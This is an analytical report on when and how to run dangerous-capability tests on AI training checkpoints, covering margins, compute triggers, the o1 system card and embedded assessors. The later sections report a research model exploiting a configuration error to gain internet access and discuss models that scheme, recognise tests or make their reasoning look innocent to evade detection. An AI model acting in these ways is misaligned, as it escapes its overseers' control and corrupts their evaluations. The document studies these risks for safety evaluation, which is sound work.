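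The delay $d$ matters most early in a run. If a model trains on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, it covers 0.2 trillion a day. A two-week assessment that begins at 10 trillion tokens ends at 12.8 trillion, so $d$ is about 1.3. One that begins at 2.5 trillion ends at 5.3 trillion, when the model has had more than twice as much training as the tested checkpoint. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. In this example, a month of training after the 2.5 trillion mark would bring the total to 3.4 times that amount. Slow, thorough tests are therefore a poor choice for the first part of a run unless training pauses for them.

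How a developer measures effective compute also affects when the next test happens. The 2024 policy defined a rise of $K$ as a performance improvement equal to that from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by $K$. Measured this way, a stable-phase checkpoint appears to have had only a half to a third of its actual training compute. A new run would therefore have to reach an eight- to twelvefold rise over the last finished model before it measured as fourfold. Once decay began, measured performance would jump and trigger a test. This is an advantage over counting training operations, since the count would hardly change during decay.

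The policy's rule for pausing had the same weakness. Anthropic promised that if it had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would monitor any newer model in pretraining and pause when that model's effective compute equalled the older model's. With raw checkpoints, the newer model could reach two or three times that level before the measurements showed that it had passed the threshold.

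### Pricing a 20-trillion-token run

Averaging checkpoints takes less compute than other ways of reducing $u$, because it needs storage but almost no training. For a model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights of one checkpoint take up 1.1 terabytes, so ten checkpoints take up 11 terabytes.

Decayed branches cost more. A developer might branch at each doubling from 2.5 trillion tokens and train each branch for 10% of the tokens so far:

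$$0.1\times(2.5+5+10)=1.75\ \text{trillion tokens},$$

or 8.75% of the run. The final model needs no branch, because it goes through the real decay. At fourfold spacing from 1.25 trillion, the branches start at 1.25 and 5 trillion tokens and cost 0.625 trillion, or 3.1%. If a developer keeps adding earlier tests at the same spacing, the total approaches $0.1/(k-1)$ of the run, which is 10% for doublings and 3.3% for fourfold steps. The last branch is always the expensive one, so starting the tests earlier adds little to the bill.

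For a rough estimate of what these plans cost, we assume a model with 55 billion active weights, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, and a chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The main run then costs about $9.2 million in chip time. The doubling plan adds $800,000 and the fourfold plan adds $290,000. Developers also pay for failed runs, experiments and idle chips, so the dollar figures are probably too low, but the percentages don't depend on the price of a chip.

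Staff time costs about as much as the branches. A targeted assessment that occupies ten people for two weeks, about the longest the Frontier Model Forum allows, costs $200,000 at an assumed $10,000 per person per week. Three rounds cost $600,000 and take up six weeks of work by specialists whom the developer can't easily replace.

The few public figures on compute used for safety give some idea of what developers accept. Anthropic's first policy called for devoting 1% of compute to elicitation, which would equal 0.2 trillion tokens in this run. Infobae reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development compute for all safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% of the inference compute being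 monitored. These percentages have different denominators, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, 8.75% of a run is a lot to use on branches alone, and 3.1% looks reasonable for a company that already accepts overhead like OpenAI's.

A branch also takes time, whereas an average of checkpoints is ready the same day. The developer may notice this delay more than the cost. With a tenth as many chips as the main run, a branch from 10 trillion tokens needs 50 days to train on its extra trillion. By then the main run has reached 20 trillion and finished. At any branching point, if the branch has a fraction $f$ of the main run's chips, the main run's token count grows by a factor of $1+0.1/f$ while the branch trains. With $f=0.1$ the factor is 2, so each result arrives just as the next branch is due. With $f=0.5$ it is 1.2. A developer that wants timely warnings from branches has to run them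 on many chips for a short period.

### Turning missed growth into a margin

A margin in compute has to become a margin in points before anyone can use it. Near the threshold, suppose the score rises by $s$ points for each doubling of effective compute, and the test has a standard error of SE. A margin that covers the missed growth, with a one-sided 95% allowance for chance, is

$$M = s\log_2 G + 1.65\,\text{SE}.$$

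Suppose that a score of 70% on a hypothetical set of 200 practice intrusions marks the dangerous level, with $s=10$ and a standard error of 3.5 points. The next table applies this example to the 20-trillion-token run, using the upper end of each range and assuming that results arrive immediately.

| Test plan | Tests before the end | Extra training (trillion tokens) | Growth missed | Score that triggers action (%) |
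|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, every 4-fold from 1.25 trillion | 2 | 0 | 8 to 12-fold | 28 |
| Raw, every 2-fold from 2.5 trillion | 3 | 0 | 4 to 6-fold | 38 |
| Raw, every 1.25-fold from 1.25 trillion | 13 | 0 | 2.5 to 3.8-fold | 45 |
| Decayed branch, every 4-fold from 1.25 trillion | 2 | 0.625 | 4-fold | 44 |
| Decayed branch, every 2-fold from 2.5 trillion | 3 | 1.75 | 2-fold | 54 |

Wide margins also have drawbacks. Under the plan in the top row, the developer has to act at 28%, and many runs that would have ended safely will reach that score. If the dangerous level were 35% instead of 70%, the trigger would be below zero, so even a score of zero would require action. The developer would then need a better-corrected checkpoint or an easier test, on which models begin to earn points long before they become dangerous.

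The value of $s$ is the weakest part of the calculation. Scores on agent tasks can sit near zero and then climb steeply, so ten points per doubling may be far too low once the climb starts. The rows also don't allow for late data or post-training, which could need a larger margin than everything in the table. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 draft, argues that developers should set their thresholds expecting other people to get more out of a model than its testers could.

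### More raw tests or fewer corrected ones

In the table, thirteen tests of raw checkpoints and two tests of corrected ones give almost the same trigger. Testing more often reduces $k$ but does not change $u$, so even daily tests of raw checkpoints would miss two- to threefold growth. A developer that needs a narrower margin than that has to correct the checkpoints.

Abilities can appear quickly, as when Index-1.9B's exam scores jumped within 7% of its run, and frequent raw tests let a developer see such a jump soon after it happens. A crossing is strong evidence at any point in training, so more tests give more chances to catch one early. A series of results also helps with forecasting, but only if all the checkpoints come from the stable phase.

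More tests mean more false alarms, though. If each test had an independent 2% chance of crossing the trigger by luck, 13 tests would produce at least one false crossing 23% of the time, compared with 4% for two. Repeating the test with fresh problems would settle most of these cases within days, so false alarms are only a minor reason to test less often.

The stronger objection, which led Anthropic to change its schedule, is that frequent rounds of testing take people away from better tests. A quick question set on a raw checkpoint can miss skill at intrusion however often the developer repeats it. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic suggested using quick question sets to trigger slower, more thorough testing when scores rise. Its 2024 policy adopted such an arrangement, starting with a preliminary assessment and requiring the comprehensive one only for a "notably more capable" model.

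For unfinished models, the best plan is probably to run automated tests often on averaged checkpoints and thorough assessments on a few decayed branches, once the developer has checked that averaged checkpoints and decayed branches score alike on the test in question. Using averaged checkpoints removes most of the reason to test raw ones.

The interval doesn't have to stay the same throughout a run. Under a note in Anthropic's 2024 policy, the official responsible for the policy could allow less than a fourfold increase in training when a model was just below a threshold. The margin formula shows how much less. With a current score $S$ and a dangerous level $\tau$, the next result has to arrive before compute grows by

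$$k_{\max}=\frac{1}{u\,d}\;2^{(\tau-S-1.65\,\text{SE})/s}.$$

In the intrusion example, a decayed branch that scores 50% allows about 2.7-fold growth if the result comes at once. A raw checkpoint with the same score and $u=3$ gives 0.9, which is less than 1, so the developer should already have acted. A decayed branch that scores 20% would allow 21-fold growth, but waiting that long would be unwise because the assumption of steady growth could easily fail over such a range.

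### Whether compute is still a good trigger

A trigger based on raw operation counts no longer makes sense. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and post-training a factor of 3. Together, these increase effective compute about 35-fold a year. At those rates, effective compute quadruples in less than five months, while the number of operations takes nearly twelve. By then, effective compute has grown about 31-fold.

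In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, so a law or policy that tested only models above it could miss some at the frontier.

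Replacing compute with pretraining loss doesn't solve the problem. Kaplan, replying to a proposal from OpenAI's Pachocki to use loss as an industry-wide speed limit, compared models' losses with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but a lower score (137 compared with 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers could game a loss limit, or respond to it by relying more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to misbehave.

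Kaplan works for one of the companies that such a limit would bind, but the losses and scores support the argument regardless of who makes it. They show that neither loss nor compute can rank finished models from different recipes. This matters much less for timing tests within a single pretraining run, where the recipe is mostly fixed and the developer knows how many tokens the model has seen. Testing at each doubling of tokens therefore remains a simple and sensible schedule, though it needs extra tests when something else changes, such as when decay starts or the data switches to the final mixture.

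Post-training needs a different trigger. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it wanted tests it could scale up and run more frequently. A calendar trigger is crude, but it will always go off. Kaplan favours capability benchmarks run after training, along with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A benchmark trigger would have detected the rise in capability from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet that did not show up in the loss. A developer using a benchmark trigger during pretraining would need corrected checkpoints, however, because a raw checkpoint's low score would delay the trigger as well as the warning.

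Laws still rely on compute, partly because a regulator can define it in advance and a developer can calculate it before training starts. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this compliance document depends on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. This division seems reasonable, because a compute threshold can determine which developers have to test but is a poor way to decide when they should test next.

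### When evidence stopped a run

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out, after strong results in preliminary tests, that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

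On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Before starting it, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations about how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety.

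It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the capability tests, because OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Astra results and the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Fortune reports that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI said only that the model may have reached that level. OpenAI's account does not tie the tests to a rise in compute.

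The standard of proof is the most useful part of the case. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting to confirm one. Anthropic's 2024 policy likewise treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. This default suits unfinished models well, because a checkpoint that already looks borderline will usually look more dangerous once training is complete.

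A company can also withdraw a promise to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause seriously. Under such a policy, a well-chosen testing interval guarantees early information but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

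OpenAI stopped again in September, this time because of a model's behaviour. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits better with an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. No capability test could match that speed, so testing cannot replace monitoring.

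OpenAI has also started to require approval at set stages. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

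Stage reviews avoid the problem of measuring compute across different recipes, and they come just before a model gains wider access. However, the research stage contains all of training, so a model could change from harmless to dangerous between two reviews. A developer can close much of that gap by splitting a long reinforcement-learning run into blocks and requiring a new test before each one. With tests at 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of the planned compute, the compute used in the run would only roughly double between results. By the reinforcement-learning stage, the model can also follow instructions and use tools, so a low score on an intrusion task is less likely to result from unfamiliarity with the test format.

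## Judging a published test of an earlier checkpoint

Readers outside an AI company can't choose when it tests a model or which checkpoint it uses. They rely on a system card, which is the report a developer publishes with a new model, or on a report from an outside evaluator. Either may describe tests of a version that the company never released. In most documented cases, the developer had already finished pretraining and changed only the post-training before release. A low score in those cases can't be due to missing learning-rate decay or missing late-stage pretraining data. Unfinished post-training and weak elicitation are likelier causes, and averaging pretraining checkpoints would fix neither.

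### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2024), the company tested refusals and similar safeguards on the released version, but tested dangerous capabilities on an earlier, "near-final" checkpoint. Further post-training between the two made the model better at following instructions and producing the requested format. The base model stayed the same, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

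The hacking results give a reason to doubt that judgement. OpenAI gave the near-final checkpoint more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The table compares the percentage it solved within 12 attempts with the results for o1-preview, which OpenAI had released three months earlier.

| Level of challenge | o1, near-final | o1-preview |
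|---|---|---|
| High school | 46 | 50 |
| Collegiate | 13 | 25 |
| Professional | 13 | 16 |

OpenAI attributes most of the gap to o1-preview's better instruction following. But OpenAI improved instruction following after the test, so if its explanation is right, the released o1 would probably have scored higher. Chance may also explain part of the gap. If about 35 of the challenges were collegiate, the 12-point gap could have a standard error of about 9 points.

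The low scores drew attention to the problem. After the analyst Dylan Patel complained that o1 looked worse than o1-preview, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon added that the tests were meant more to certify that a model isn't dangerous than to measure its full capability. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the tests give a lower bound on capability, while deciding that a model is safe requires an upper bound. OpenAI also calls the results a lower bound in its system card. The objection is good, and Roon's defence strengthens it, because understating a model's capability does more harm when the score is used to certify safety than when it is used to advertise the model.

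OpenAI added the passage about the two versions on 19 December, two weeks after the release. It confirmed thezvi's suspicion that the dangerous-capability tests used the older version. OpenAI ran the refusal tests on the released model, though thezvi had assumed that they used the older version too. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, not the finished model as thezvi had thought probable. By 19 December OpenAI had launched an improved o1, which the card doesn't cover.

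### Other models

Outside evaluators have worked with early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledged that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, did not have the final version. The final model could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI thought both improvements were relevant to the abilities tested. Readers of the report could at least tell that the results probably understated the final model's abilities.

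Vague wording, such as a mention of a "final sweep" of tests before launch, does not prove that the developer tested the weights it released. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests throughout training and a final sweep before launch. The o1 card contains the same sentence, but its dangerous-capability results come from the near-final checkpoint.

OpenAI did better with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that it released soon afterwards. Again, it made small post-training improvements to the same base model after a near-final checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, it used that checkpoint only for red teaming (attempts by experts to make the model misbehave) and two human studies of persuasion, and ran every other evaluation on the launched model. This division is sensible because human studies are slow, but the human results still rest on OpenAI's judgement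 that the later changes didn't matter.

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. An assessor with both can measure the difference between them, but a reader still has to check which version produced each published number.

For its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), Anthropic tested six snapshots, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the released model. Some did better in biology and chemistry and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic based its assessment largely on the highest score any snapshot achieved. This guards against understating capability because of an unlucky choice of checkpoint, although picking the highest score inflates the result somewhat, as with NVIDIA's best-of-three averages.

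### The dispute of 2025

Testing near-final versions drew wider criticism in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on checkpoints it later improved. A former member of the company's technical staff told the newspaper that it was bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched.

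In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different shortcut. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models customised for dangerous tasks, but the newspaper reported that it had done so only in a limited way, with an older model. Adler said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping its commitment, and that developers who skipped such tests might underestimate the worst risks.

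Even if OpenAI's reply is true of the weights, a small change in post-training can raise a score considerably if the model was failing mainly because it ignored instructions, as OpenAI's explanation of the o1 results implies. Adler's remedy would also have helped. If OpenAI had fine-tuned the near-final o1 on harmless hacking exercises before the test, the model would have learned much of the instruction following it lacked, and the choice of version would have mattered less.

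A rushed test of the released model can understate its capability by more than a careful test of a near-final checkpoint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for earlier models such as o1, and that METR expected higher scores with more elicitation.

### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposed in 2026 that outside parties should assess whole training runs. It values earlier checkpoints because they may show misaligned behaviour that later training hides. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. Tests of the final model can catch a scheming model that is careless about when it misbehaves or whose reasoning people can follow, but they fail if the model is careful and its reasoning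 is unreadable.

Apollo expects both problems to develop gradually. When a model first discovers how to game its training, it will probably have to work out the strategy in its written reasoning. With practice it needs fewer words, especially if training penalises length. Training for a pleasant manner may make the remaining words sound innocent. The developer may also notice alarming reasoning and fine-tune the model to write more harmless-looking reasoning, which removes the evidence but perhaps not the cause.

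Early results therefore mean something different in tests for scheming than in capability tests. Signs of scheming in an early checkpoint count against the final model even if it passes every test, unless the developer can show what removed the behaviour. One of Apollo's arguments does involve capability, though. A model that is both capable and misaligned might be dangerous even to test, so finding the misalignment in a weaker checkpoint would be safer.

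There is still little evidence on whether scheming becomes harder to detect as training continues. Apollo Research thinks there is only a little over a 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect at the end, and nobody has yet seen coherent scheming emerge in a real training run. Apollo's *All Science Papers* describes a related effect in two OpenAI models trained against covert misbehaviour. After that training, the share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3, so some of the improvement in behaviour may have come from recognising the test.

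More recently, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 put such reasoning into words less often than GPT-5.5 did. Apollo suggests that GPT-5.6 may recognise tests so easily that it does so without spelling this out. If so, either a rise or a fall in the figure could mean that a model recognises tests more easily, so the figure is hard to use as evidence for the theory. Comparing checkpoints from a single run would give a clearer picture than comparing different models.

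The lightest assessment that Apollo proposes needs only checkpoints. Evaluators could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. A deeper assessment would cover the fine-tuning data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's attempts at them. Evaluators could also review the developer's decisions, such as what it changed after an alarming result.

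Secrecy is the main obstacle to these assessments, because training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets and evaluators can't unlearn them. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The work can run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, which gives it an interest in their adoption, but developers could try the lightest kind with little effort.

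Apollo Research has made more limited use of earlier checkpoints. *Scheming research* summarises Apollo's July 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. Apollo found no evidence that the new model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

### What embedded assessors can see

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Infobae's *Anthropic concede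 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need to know how a model was trained as well as have access to it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The company's list of what they may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on the assessment. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

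| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Models and checkpoints | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Relevant checkpoints from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers unnoticed | Selected models and training checkpoints | Four months; information from staff needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation |
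| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and training runs | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who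 are not pre-approved. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Outside evaluators need time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Pilots of six weeks to four months are a clear improvement on six days.

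These programmes so far offer little evidence on whether a checkpoint's capability score held up. OpenAI's four assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is meant to repeat a biology or hacking test on the final model. Under its terms, Transluce probably also couldn't publish a comparison between a released model and a checkpoint that OpenAI had kept internal. The closest match is the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio's ongoing review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

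An embedded assessor could answer many questions about a checkpoint without revealing trade secrets. For example, it could confirm, without publishing the schedule, that the learning rate had fully decayed before a test.

### Questions to put to a report

A reader should first decide whether the score has to support a claim about the tested weights, about what someone could make of them, or about the final model. These questions then show how much weight it can bear:

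1. What stage of training had the tested version reached, and how much remained?
2. What was the learning rate at that checkpoint, compared with its peak and its planned final value?
3. What data was still to come, and did it resemble the test?
4. Did the testers average checkpoints, decay a copy or fine-tune the model before the test? If so, did they check that the correction worked on this model?
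5. What tools, number of attempts and length limits did the model have, and how many failures came from format or tool errors?
6. What score would have triggered action, and does the margin cover both the understatement and any growth before the next test?
7. Did anyone repeat the test on the final model, and did they publish both scores?

For a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, the answers to the second and third questions may explain much of the missing capability. For a checkpoint from after pretraining, those questions become how much reinforcement learning remained and on what kinds of task. The next table applies all seven questions to o1's hacking result.

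| Question | What OpenAI reports | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Near-final, in post-training | How much training separated the two versions |
| Learning rate | The base model did not change, so pretraining decay was presumably over | The rate during the remaining post-training |
| Data to come | Later training improved instruction and format following | Whether it included agent or programming tasks |
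| Correction | A judgement that the results carry over | How many points the later training added |
| Elicitation | 12 attempts, up to 60 rounds of tool use in each, standard hacking tools | How many failures were due to format or tool errors |
| Margin | A "low" rating, because o1 did not sufficiently advance real-world exploitation | What score would have meant "medium" |
| Retest | Refusal tests on the released version | The released version's hacking score |

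The gap in elicitation could be large. METR estimated that about 70% of an earlier o1 checkpoint's failures on METR's own agent tasks were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. If a model solves 40% of a set of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious, fixing half of those spurious failures would raise its score to 61%. METR's tasks were not hacking challenges, so its estimate can't be used to correct OpenAI's result, but it shows that elicitation could matter more than the choice between two late checkpoints.

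A reader can still make a rough correction from the card. If o1-preview followed instructions better than the tested o1 checkpoint, and the released o1 caught up, then o1-preview's scores of 50%, 25% and 16% are a more reasonable minimum for the released model than the checkpoint's scores. OpenAI also rated o1-preview "low" for cybersecurity, so this correction does not change the rating. A larger correction might, but a reader can't tell without the score that separates "low" from "medium".

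Repeating the hacking challenges on the released model would have made most of the other gaps unimportant, and OpenAI did run automated tests of this kind on the launched o3-mini. When the tested checkpoint is near-final, a reader should therefore ask first for the final model's score on the same tests. If the checkpoint comes from the middle of pretraining, the final model may be months away, and until it exists the reader has to rely on the answers to the first six questions.
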